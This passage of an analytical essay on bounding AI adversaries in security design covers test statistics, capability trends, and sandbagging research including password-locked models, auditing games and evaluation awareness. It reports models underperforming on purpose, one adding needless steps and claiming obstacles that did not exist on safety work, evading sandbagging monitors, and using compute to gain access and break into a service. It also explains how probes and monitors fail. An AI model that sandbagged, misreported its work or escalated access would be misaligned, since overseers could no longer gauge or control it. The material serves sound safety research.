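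Dividing the attack into stages can reduce the number of trials needed. If the adversary has to complete three stages in order, and succeeds at each at most 1 percent of the time even after completing the earlier ones, it completes all three at most once in a million attempts. Testing this takes 300 trials per stage without a success, or 900 in all, and the evaluators complete the earlier stages before each trial. Each limit has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the confidence that all three hold is only about 85 percent. The calculation also covers only this route, and a more inventive adversary may find a way to skip a stage.

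### Tests that differ from the target

The rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real attempts. AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks contains only six that would take a human expert eight hours or more. If a model failed each of them 50 times, that would make 300 trials without a success, but on only six tasks. A model that could do 39 percent of all such tasks would still have a 5 percent chance of meeting six that it couldn't do, so the upper limit on its chance of success at a new task is 39 percent rather than 1 percent.

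Even that figure is valid only if the six tasks were drawn at random from everything the adversary might attack. They weren't, and a real adversary picks the targets that suit it. AISI's simulated networks are easier than most real ones in some ways, since they have no active defenders and the attacker starts with a foothold inside. But AISI runs its narrow tasks with simple agent software and a small token budget, which lowers the scores. These errors don't necessarily cancel out.

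The model may also notice that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Even a model that does not deliberately underperform may approach an obvious simulation differently from a working company network.

### Extending a trend

A test covers only the models that exist when evaluators run it. To plan for future models, evaluators can measure a series of models and extrapolate the trend. AISI does this with time horizons at 80 percent success, allowing at most 2.5 million tokens per task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was 16 minutes.

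In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would make it 2.8 times as long after a year. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing 5.9-fold per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed so far above both trends that the test suite could not measure the limits of their abilities.

AISI checked its estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The next two models still fell outside the trend. The check measures how much the trend depends on any one past model, so it can't predict whether the next model will follow it.

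Other groups found similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found one of 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This agreement offers limited reassurance because the groups test many of the same models and a sudden jump would surprise all of them.

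It can also take months to tell a jump from a faster trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses an index that merges many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump, after which progress continued at the old pace. In November, the card for Mythos 5.2 reported that a change of slope now fitted better, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

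Part of the difference came from including more of Anthropic's unreleased models, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A trend based only on public models therefore underestimates an adversary that runs inside an AI company.

An 80 percent horizon is also a poor guide to rare successes, which matter most when the adversary can try many times. Suppose that the odds of success fall to a quarter each time a task becomes five times as long. This is an illustrative assumption. For a model with a 16-minute horizon, it gives:

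| Length of task for a human expert | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 80 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 6.7 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 33 hours | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| 167 hours | 1 to 64 | 1.5% |

The model would complete about one in 65 tasks that take an expert a month, although its horizon is only 15 minutes. Reliability may actually fall faster or slower than this as tasks get longer. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, which is too short to show how quickly the reliability of Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 falls.

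### Asking experts

Researchers cannot run 300 controlled trials of attack routes such as bribing or seducing an engineer. For these routes, the usual substitute is structured expert judgement, in which panel members answer the same fixed questions and the organisers combine their answers. RAND's ratings of attack routes are the most developed example in AI security.

For the study of stolen research ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten contributed separately. The experts judged each route yes or no, and the researchers combined these votes into scores from 1 to 5. A middling score can therefore mean that the experts were split, and it does not represent a 50 percent chance of success. The researchers also compared the perceived strength of each class of attacker with that of the defences, and used the gaps to adjust security levels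 that looked too weak or too strong.

This method covers a wide range of attacks. The panel was most concerned about intelligence gathered through people, including employees who let something slip in conversation, which no cyber benchmark measures. But the experts were rating human attackers, and their scores are hard to check against real thefts, which victims may never notice or report.

Experts' forecasts about AI are easier to check, and several recent ones were too low, including AISI's prediction about Zero Energy. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected much acceleration either.

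People can also err in the other direction about tools they use every day. Anthropic's technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which METR suspects was an overestimate. Organisers can correct for some of these errors with a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the organisers already know. Questions from last year's AI forecasts would work well for this.

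### Deriving a safety margin

A designer can turn past errors into a safety margin, a factor by which to multiply today's measured ability before checking whether the defence still holds:

margin = 2^(t/D) × E.

Here t is the time from the last measurement until the guarantee expires, D is the doubling time of the trend, and E is the factor by which earlier forecasts fell short.

AISI's results allow a rough estimate of E. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a 16-minute horizon. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best model seven months later should have had a horizon of about 45 minutes. By then, Mythos Preview was completing every task of eight hours or more, so its horizon was probably at least eight hours, about 11 times the forecast. The true error could be smaller if Sonnet 4.5 was below the trend, or larger because eight hours is a minimum.

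The margin for other periods depends on what caused the miss. If it was a one-time jump, the designer should allow for another jump of the same size, so E stays at 11. If progress has permanently sped up, the horizon grows thirtyfold every seven months, and a forecast based on the old trend becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends.

| Time until the guarantee expires | Old trend only | Old trend plus another jump | Faster trend |
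|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 27 | 18 |
| 12 months | 5.9 | 65 | 340 |

Frequent reviews greatly reduce the margin needed to cover a faster trend, but they help less with jumps. Even a three-month guarantee needs a 17-fold margin if another jump could come tomorrow.

Adding nine bits to a random key more than offsets a factor of 340, because it multiplies the number of guesses by 512. The same factor would defeat a defence that depends on the attack being difficult. Suppose the best current model has an 80 percent horizon of 12 hours. On the illustrative curve above, its success rate falls to 1.5 percent for attacks 625 times as long, or 7,500 hours of expert work. For the rate to stay that low for a year, the attack would have to take 44,000 hours on the old trend, about 490,000 with another jump and over 2.5 million on the faster trend, and few systems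 are that hard to break into.

A designer concerned only about adversaries with downloadable models has slightly more time. These models lag by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, less than the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for an earlier group. A cautious designer would count on four months at most, and less if the gap keeps narrowing.

### Arguments from inability

AI companies have long used test results to argue that a model is safe to release because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicting that these arguments would fail within a year. By late 2026, companies had stopped making them for some dangers but still relied on them for others.

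OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as Critical, making it the first model OpenAI has released at that level. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The case for releasing it therefore rests on safeguards, such as monitoring and training against misuse, rather than on limits to its hacking ability. Tests of these safeguards have statistical limits too, and OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the safeguards are reliable across settings.

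Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 still bases its safety argument on the model's inability in three areas: developing novel chemical or biological weapons, automating AI research, and conducting fully autonomous cyber operations with new attack methods. Anthropic can't confidently rule out that the model could give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, so it assumes the model can and applies the matching safeguards. Assuming an ability that can't be confidently ruled out is also the right default for a security designer.

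The evidence on novel weapons is mostly expert opinion. Specialists found that the model produced few original ideas and showed poor strategic judgement, and none has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading expert. But Anthropic acknowledges that even experienced researchers find it hard to get the most scientific help out of a model, so low ratings may partly reflect how people used it. In an exercise on a crop disease, the best team of general biologists working with the model outscored a team with plant specialists on every measure.

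The margin was already thin in June, when Anthropic called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The threshold has also changed from AI that could "significantly help" people make such weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Because the new threshold is harder to reach, a repeated finding that models haven't crossed it does not mean that their abilities have stayed the same.

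One of Anthropic's arguments about AI research could be adapted to set an upper limit. In CoBench, an internal test, a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the causes of problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic reasons that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent. Mythos 5.1 scored less, so it presumably can't replace them. The conclusion follows if the 85 percent figure is right and the score reflects the model's best work. Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations than Opus 5 on the same token budget, which may have lowered its score, though Anthropic doubts the effect was large.

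The older automated tests no longer help, since recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them and Anthropic has stopped running them. Its main evidence is now the experience of its staff, who don't find the model close to replacing them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's February 2026 conclusion had already relied mainly on staff opinion, from a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) would probably have rejected the inability argument on the evidence Anthropic gave, though it agreed with the conclusion on other grounds.

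METR also tested Mythos 5.1 itself, with ten working days of access. The model did very well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, where it got constant feedback, but it fell short of experts on the two tasks that needed the most judgement. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

By November, the argument had become harder to sustain. One of Anthropic's criteria is whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate from the Mythos 5.2 card that the pace was 1.88 times the earlier rate (95 percent interval 1.62 to 2.28), and objects that Anthropic couldn't rule out a figure above 2. This doesn't prove that the company had crossed its threshold, because AI may not account for all of the increase. But the objection is correct about upper limits, because the number to compare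 with 2 is the top of the interval, 2.28. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

### How directly each resource can be measured

Tests of ability are one way to estimate an adversary's limits, but a designer hardly needs them for some resources. The table ranks the five resources from most to least directly measurable.

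| Resource | What people can count or check | What they have to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips, electricity and tokens | Chips the adversary could take over |
| Number of attempts | Requests that reach the real target | Hostile attempts that look like ordinary use |
| Access | Permissions and connections | What the adversary could reach through flaws or people |
| Coordination among copies | Copies running on known hardware | Whether and how well they act together |
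| Knowledge | Scores on known facts and skills | Methods that nobody else has discovered |

Access ranks below attempts because a complete list of permissions can still miss a connection that someone left open by mistake, whereas a server that processes every request can count them all. Coordination is hard to measure, but a designer can assume without testing that all the copies act as one, which is the worst case. Knowledge has no comparable worst case. Evaluators can give a model unsolved problems, but failure on one set is weak evidence that it would fail at another problem, such as finding a fast attack on AES.

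## When the model may be hiding its abilities

A failed test is evidence about a model's limits only if the model was trying to pass. A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test. A developer might train a model to sandbag to deceive auditors, or a model with aims of its own might do it because a high score would bring restrictions. Either way, the designer of a security guarantee would underestimate the adversary's abilities.

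*Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is underperformance relative to an ability that the evaluators may not know. This makes it hard to measure, because evaluators run the test to find out what the model can do.

### Weak elicitation, refusal and sandbagging

A capable model can also score low without hiding anything. The evaluators may have given it too few tokens or poor tools, which is called weak elicitation, or the model or a filter around it may have refused the task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes refusals that outside testers of Claude Fable 5 encountered. When Anthropic's safeguards flagged a question sent through the API, the tester got no answer. The tester could retry the question on the older Claude Opus 4.8 or score it as a failure, but neither result measures what Fable 5 can do.

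Refusals are usually visible in the transcript, and evaluators can often get around them by testing a version of the model without safeguards. Weak elicitation tends to improve with a larger budget or better tools. These remedies may not work if the model is deliberately underperforming.

Real cases don't always fit one of these descriptions. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, it added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as work on AI capabilities or as safety research. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that Astra completed about 16 percent of the hidden grading items with the capabilities description, but only about 10 percent with the safety description. Telling the model to be careful widened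 the gap by half.

Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggests a simpler explanation, that the model finds the tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. That behavior would fall between refusal and sandbagging. The motive matters for predicting what Astra will do next, but whatever the motive, a designer who had seen only the 10 percent would have underestimated the model.

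### What a low score is worth

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 percent chance that a model can carry out a certain attack. An able model that tries its best scores low on their test 5 percent of the time, and an unable one scores low 95 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are able and 800 are not. If they all try, 10 of the able models and 760 of the others score low. The probability that a low-scoring model is able is therefore

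10 / (10 + 760) ≈ 1.3%.

Now suppose that an able model hides its ability 30 percent of the time. Of the 200 able models, 60 score low on purpose and 7 of the remaining 140 score low by accident. The probability becomes

67 / (67 + 760) ≈ 8.1%.

The low score still counts for something, but the remaining risk is six times as large. The result depends heavily on how often able models hide:

| Chance that an able model hides its ability | Chance that a low-scoring model is able |
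|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 3.7% |
| 30% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 12.1% |
| 100% | 20.8% |

In the last row, the test is worthless. A low score makes it slightly more likely that the model has the ability, because the only models that score high are those that lack the ability and do so by luck.

Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem. If every model tries, a second independent low score cuts the chance that the model is able from 1.3 percent to 0.07 percent. If 30 percent of able models hide their ability every time, the second score cuts that chance only from 8.1 percent to 7.7 percent. The 3-over-n rule for clean records has the same weakness, since 300 failures limit the success rate only for attempts in which the model tries as hard as it would in an attack.

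Nobody has measured the 30 percent for any real model, so a designer should try a range of values. Experiments can at least show whether models can hide their abilities and which methods reveal them.

### Experiments with locked abilities

In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues showed that models can underperform selectively. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it gave wrong answers to questions that it readily answered correctly under control instructions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that the model's general performance held up.

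These models were following instructions. In another experiment described in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a model had the goal of advancing mathematics and learned that its developers would not deploy it if it got more than half the answers right. It scored lower than it did without that information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This is closer to a model acting on its own aims, although the researchers had supplied both the goal and the threat.

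To test methods of recovering a hidden ability, researchers need models whose real ability they know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They measured each model's full ability with the password, then tried to recover it without the password on tasks that included writing code, solving mathematics problems and answering multiple-choice questions.

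Further training of a finished model, called fine-tuning, worked very well when the demonstrations were good. On tasks with long answers, a single worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains so little information. When the demonstrations came from a mediocre model, the locked model ended up better than that model but often well short of its own real ability, no matter how many examples were used.

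*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of eliciting locked abilities from models, including prompts with worked examples, training against refusals, and training on demonstrations. According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), the results showed that methods based on fine-tuning are generally the most effective.

### Why demonstrations work and rewards can fail

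Training a model on a demonstration adjusts its weights to make each token of the demonstrated answer more likely. The model can't control what it is trained on, because someone else wrote the answer. One example is far too little to teach a model to program, so if training on one example raises its scores across a whole set of programming problems, the model probably had most of the skill already.

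Reinforcement learning works differently. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In one common method, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and training pushes each answer up or down according to

(its score − the group's average score) / the spread of the group's scores.

Suppose a model writes eight answers, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If one answer is correct, the average is 1/8, so training makes the correct answer more likely and the other seven less likely. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that produces a correct answer once in a million attempts has only about a 1 percent chance of producing any correct answers in 10,000 attempts.

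Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on rewards recovered most of the hidden ability when the locked model's weak answers were sometimes right. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that almost never solved the problems.

Jang and colleagues studied models that strategically avoid exploring. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, to underperform on certain tasks. On a set of programming problems, the original model passed about 65 percent of the test cases. The altered model did as well in ordinary use, but passed only about 20 percent when the problem contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Training the most thoroughly altered version on rewards left it near 20 percent, but training it on correct solutions from a smaller model restored its full performance in about 100 steps.

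In a related experiment on writing code for AI chips, a model only told to do badly recovered within 100 steps of training on rewards, while one trained to do badly kept doing so for more than 500. Jang and colleagues had to build this resistance to training into the models. They also found that current frontier models sometimes reason about holding back if they know enough about their training, but that isn't evidence that any of them has successfully resisted that training.

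#### Tasks that no person can demonstrate

Good demonstrations of a superhuman ability may not exist. Before July 2026, for example, nobody could have written out Claude's attack on the HAWK signature scheme for another model to imitate.

Evaluators could train the model on the hardest problems that people can solve, then test it on harder ones. Greenblatt and colleagues found, encouragingly, that training a locked model on mathematics problems of one difficulty also recovered its performance at other difficulties. But every problem was within human reach, and the model had been locked on all of them. Training on a subject in which the model had not been locked did little to recover its performance in the locked subjects.

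If success is easy to check, evaluators can train the model with rewards instead of demonstrations. For example, a program can test whether an exploit works even if no person could have written it. But the model has to produce a working exploit at least occasionally, which a sandbagging model may never do. Both of the main training methods can therefore fail for superhuman abilities, in which case a low score after training is little better evidence that the model lacks the ability than a low score before it.

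### The auditing games

Researchers who experiment with locked abilities usually know from the start that the model is hiding something, but in practice evaluators have to find out whether it is. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could do this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed unless they received a password, and a blue team had to identify the underperforming ones. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to attract suspicion.

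In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal processing. It classified one of the five models correctly. It estimated a probability above 90 percent that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and wrote that it was confident "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". But Cedar was sandbagging on most of the tasks. The red team had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural.

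Yew, one of the honest models, was a copy of a small model with extra layers that only made it look larger. The blue team expected more from a model of that size and mistook its ordinary errors for deliberate ones. A model's size is therefore poor evidence of what it should be able to do.

Examining internal processing worked somewhat better. The blue team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect deception. The probes gave high readings for Cedar across many tasks, but they also gave high readings for the double negatives, and the team didn't trust the results enough to act on them. Probes also struggle to generalise from one type of deception to another, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

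In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It caught Cedar because fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration sharply raised Cedar's scores. The team also cleared one honest model, but it now missed Oak, the other sandbagger, and finished with two correct out of five. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. Training it on demonstrations of other tasks did not reveal this, and the team ran out of time to train it on a hacking challenge. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

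A rise in the score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. One honest model gained 10 points on science questions after the same training. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so the other 22 or so came from better elicitation or from learning the task. This is a serious problem for an auditor who has to decide whether a model was sandbagging, but it matters much less to a designer who wants an upper limit on the adversary, because the designer can use the score after training whether or not the model was dishonest before.

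The games included only four sandbagging models, counting a practice round, which is too few to give a reliable success rate. Even if a method recovers the ability of all four models, its true success rate could be as low as 47 percent (the 95 percent lower limit). At that rate, a low score after training would reduce the chance that a model has the ability from 8.1 percent to about 5 percent. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with passwords may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

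### Models that recognise tests

A model that sandbags only on tests has to recognise when it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on each of six models to separate test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. Given random pairs with one prompt of each kind, all six probes scored the test prompt higher more than 70 percent of the time at the best layer, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models therefore contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but it could partly reflect differences in style that the models never use.

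According to work cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a model's ability to recognise a test varies independently of its ability to act on that recognition. The evidence on how often one leads to the other is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that adding or removing statements such as "this is a test" in a model's reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. In another study it cites, similar changes altered how often models took covert actions. Most of this research is about whether models behave better when they think someone is watching, so it provides little evidence about whether they also become less capable.

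The newest models mention tests more often than earlier ones. OpenAI reports that in simulated coding sessions, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, the rate was 41.1 percent for Astra and 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and 50.6 percent for Astra at its highest setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator of another model declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

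The trend continued in the autumn. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google's Gemini 4 recognised tests much more often than its predecessor, though the effect on its results is unclear. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Rates based on a model's reasoning are lower limits, because they count only the cases in which the model writes that it suspects a test.

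#### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the most direct evidence of sandbagging. OpenAI explains that when a model does badly, its actions alone can't show whether it failed on purpose. The chain of thought can reveal this only if the model writes down what it is doing.

That assumption is becoming less safe. OpenAI measured how often models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of around 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 percent. Astra can also do much longer tasks without writing any reasoning. When OpenAI told it to underperform on evaluations, it did so without alerting monitors designed to detect sandbagging. In a passage that Transformer quotes, OpenAI wrote that if the model tried to sandbag covertly,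 "we would likely be unable to catch it".

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that require a lot of written reasoning should still leave evidence. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Finding no suspicious reasoning now justifies a smaller reduction in the estimated chance that a model is hiding its abilities than it did a year ago.

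### Evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation

Some evidence, such as chip logs, stays the same even if the model answers questions badly on purpose, but chip logs don't show how much work the model can do per token. That figure comes from tests, so sandbagging can distort it. If a model used three times as many tokens in the tests as it needed, the earlier estimate of $140 million for matching an OC5 operation should have been about $47 million.

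Access lists have a similar limitation. An administrator can check what access the model has been granted without asking it anything, but the access it could obtain depends partly on its hacking skill, which it may be hiding. A physical cap on outgoing data doesn't have this weakness.

Comparing a model's performance on related tasks can expose a suspicious gap. A model that is excellent at programming and debugging should normally be fairly good at finding security flaws. Suppose past models' hacking scores differed by about 5 points from the scores predicted by their programming. A model with a predicted score of 80 and an actual score of 55 would then be far outside the usual range. The developer's records should show whether the gap has an innocent cause, such as filtered training data. But if a model underperforms on all the tasks, as Cedar did, the comparison will not reveal a gap.

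Good results on related tasks also raise the chance that a low-scoring model is able. If they raise the initial probability that a model is able from 20 to 60 percent, 600 of the 1,000 models are able. With a 30 percent chance of hiding, 180 of them score low on purpose and 21 by accident, while 380 of the 400 unable models also score low. The chance that a low-scoring model is able is then 201 out of 581, or about 35 percent. A designer could hardly rely on the model being unable, even though the test result is the same.

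Evaluators can also compare a model's performance across matched tasks, which exposed Astra's underperformance without requiring it to admit anything. *Propensities Please* describes a harmless data-analysis test in which the model is told that it will lose some of its abilities if it scores well. A model that deliberately does badly on this test is willing to sandbag, but that doesn't show that it sandbagged on any other test. If it does well, it may not have believed the warning.

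Evaluators can also compare the model with copies whose weights have small random changes, which normally make a model worse. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, moderate changes temporarily improved models on the tasks where they were holding back, but worsened their performance elsewhere. The model can't prevent this by giving a better explanation of its failures. Taylor and colleagues got more ambiguous results when they disturbed their models' internal activity instead, so the absence of an improvement isn't strong evidence of honesty.

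None of these comparisons gives an upper limit on an ability that the model has never shown. For that, the designer needs a bound that doesn't depend on the model's abilities, such as the length of a random key. A model with hidden abilities is no better at guessing the key than one without them.

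## Joining the limits into one definition

An adversary that can't guess a random key could instead earn money and pay an employee for the key, without coming near the limit on guesses. So a designer who limits each of the five resources separately also has to check whether the adversary can use one to get more of another.

### How one resource buys another

Suppose a company gives an AI agent 1,000 chip-hours, lets it email each employee once and forbids it to use any other machine. The agent uses its compute to write 5,000 different emails, each an attempt to learn something useful. One reply reveals which version of a program the company runs. The agent finds a flaw in that version and breaks into a server with idle chips. It has now exceeded its limits on access and compute, although each limit looked sound when the designer considered it separately. OpenAI's models carried out part of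 such a chain in July 2026, when they used compute to get internet access and then broke into Hugging Face.

How far the adversary can get by repeating the cycle depends on how much compute each round returns. If it starts with C chip-hours and gains r new chip-hours for each one it spends, its total is

C + rC + r²C + … = C / (1 − r),

provided that r is below 1. Starting from 1,000 chip-hours, the adversary can use 2,000 in total if r is 0.5 and 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until the adversary runs out of machines to take over. A better model probably has a higher r, so it is risky to rely on r staying below 1.

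### The joint budget

A joint budget limits everything the adversary can hold after any sequence of exchanges. To test a proposed budget, the designer checks whether each possible exchange could take an adversary from inside the budget to outside it. If no single exchange can, no sequence of exchanges can, because each exchange starts where the last one ended. The company's limits fail this test because the agent can turn its knowledge of a flaw into access to the server.

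The designer's list of exchanges, like a strategy set, may be incomplete, so it is safer to limit a resource where it reaches the target than where the adversary obtains it. For example, a server that counts wrong passwords across all accounts limits the number of guesses, no matter how the adversary obtained the means to make them.

A joint budget also has to measure each resource in its own unit. Wang and colleagues point out that a limit on the share of training data an attacker can poison and a limit on its queries restrict different resources, so neither attack can be called stronger. *When LLMs Team Up* (2026) sets three caps for a team of attacking agents, on tokens, time and the risk of detection. A designer using these caps would still have to consider trade-offs between them, since the agents could, for example, work more slowly to attract less attention.

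### A daily electricity auction

In a hypothetical electricity market, power plant owners offer electricity for each hour of the next day. The operator accepts the cheapest offers until they meet demand, and pays every accepted seller the price of the most expensive accepted offer. If that price is €60 per megawatt-hour, a dam owner who offered electricity at €5 also receives €60. A seller with many plants may therefore gain by holding some of them back, so that the operator has to accept a more expensive offer.

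AI agents bid on behalf of the hydroelectric dams. They may bid up to €4,000, because water saved today can be sold tomorrow and nobody can check what it is worth. All other plants must bid at cost, which is never above €90. The market has 15,000 megawatts (MW) of capacity, and demand never exceeds 10,000 MW.

The asset to protect is the hourly price, and the harm is a price above €90. At a price of €4,000, buyers would overpay by about €39 million in one hour of peak demand.

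The operator designed the auction with such agents in mind. An offer stays in force until its seller changes it, so an attacker can't remove a plant from the auction by blocking messages. Each change carries an eight-digit tag, which the seller computes from the message and secret random bits that the operator delivered in person. A forged tag has at most a 1 in 100 million chance of being right, however much the forger can compute. After 20 wrong tags in a day from all senders together, the auction computer accepts no more changes until the next day. A small program, which the operator has proved correct, passes only well-formed messages to the computer.

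| Resource | Limit | Source | Margin | Observation that would void it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | None | Assumed | Not needed | A check that turns out to rely on computational security |
| Knowledge | Everything except the secret bits | Assumed; sealed hardware enforces the exception | Not needed | Secret bits found outside the hardware |
| Access to AI-run plants | 3,000 MW, for selling only | Enforced at registration | 25 percent above the 2,400 MW measured today | More than 3,000 MW registered, or an undeclared agent |
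| Access to rival plants | One plant of up to 1,500 MW | Assumed | 500 MW of spare capacity | A second rival plant missing in the same hour |
| Access to messages and computers | Every message, but not the auction computer | Enforced by the proved program and locked hardware | None | Any unexplained change to the computer |
| Attempts | 20 wrong tags a day | Enforced by the auction computer | Doubled to 40, in case a backup computer keeps its own count | More than 40 wrong tags in a day |
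| Coordination | All AI agents act as one | Assumed | Not needed | None, since this is already the worst case |

If the agents hold back all 3,000 MW, the other plants can still supply 12,000 MW. If one rival plant of 1,500 MW is also unavailable because of bribery or a breakdown, 10,500 MW remain. That is enough to meet demand, so the price can't exceed €90 whatever the agents bid.

To remove a second rival plant without bribing anyone, the agents have to forge a tag. At 40 tries a day they can make 14,600 tries in a year, and their chance of success is at most 14,600 in 100 million, or about 0.015 percent. The designer rounds this up and writes:

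> During 2027, AI agents will have at most a 0.02 percent chance of raising an hourly price above €90 if they run at most 3,000 MW, control at most one rival plant of up to 1,500 MW, submit at most 40 wrong tags a day, and cannot reach the secret bits or the auction computer. This bound holds however much they compute, know or coordinate.

This has the same form as the cryptographers' statement with t, q and ε, but it needs no t. The guarantee covers only the price. The agents could still use up the day's 20 wrong tags to stop a plant that breaks down from withdrawing its offer, and the operator would need a separate guarantee to cover that case.

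### Following the exchanges

The designer can now check whether the agents can use one resource to get past the limit on another. More compute lets the agents write more forged messages, but the auction computer still stops after 20 wrong tags. The published prices may reveal rivals' costs, which the specification already assumes the agents know. The agents can spend their earnings on more chips, but the guarantee assumes no limit on compute.

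Money can also buy plants and bribe staff. At €90 per MWh, 3,000 MW of capacity earns up to €6.5 million a day. The dams' owners could spend this on more plants, but the operator would refuse to register more than 3,000 MW of AI-run capacity. The agents could bribe the staff of one rival plant and stay within the budget, but nothing prevents them from bribing the staff of a second plant, which would take them outside it. Adding 1,000 MW of capacity to the budget would cover the second plant but not a third.

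The limit of one rival plant is the weakest part of the specification. RAND's experts thought an operation with $1 million would probably succeed at bribery, and these agents could earn far more than that.

### Raising one limit at a time

| Change | Consequence | Does the guarantee survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A million times more compute | None | Yes |
| Agents learn every rival's offer | None | Yes |
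| Agents learn the secret bits | They can withdraw rival plants | No |
| AI-run capacity rises to 3,400 MW | 10,100 MW remain for a demand of 10,000 MW | Yes |
| AI-run capacity rises to 3,600 MW | 9,900 MW remain | No |
| Agents control two rival plants | 9,000 MW remain | No |
| 40,000 wrong tags a day | The chance of a forgery rises to as much as 15 percent | No |
| Agents may also buy 1,000 MW | Demand rises to 11,000 MW, and 10,500 MW remain | No |

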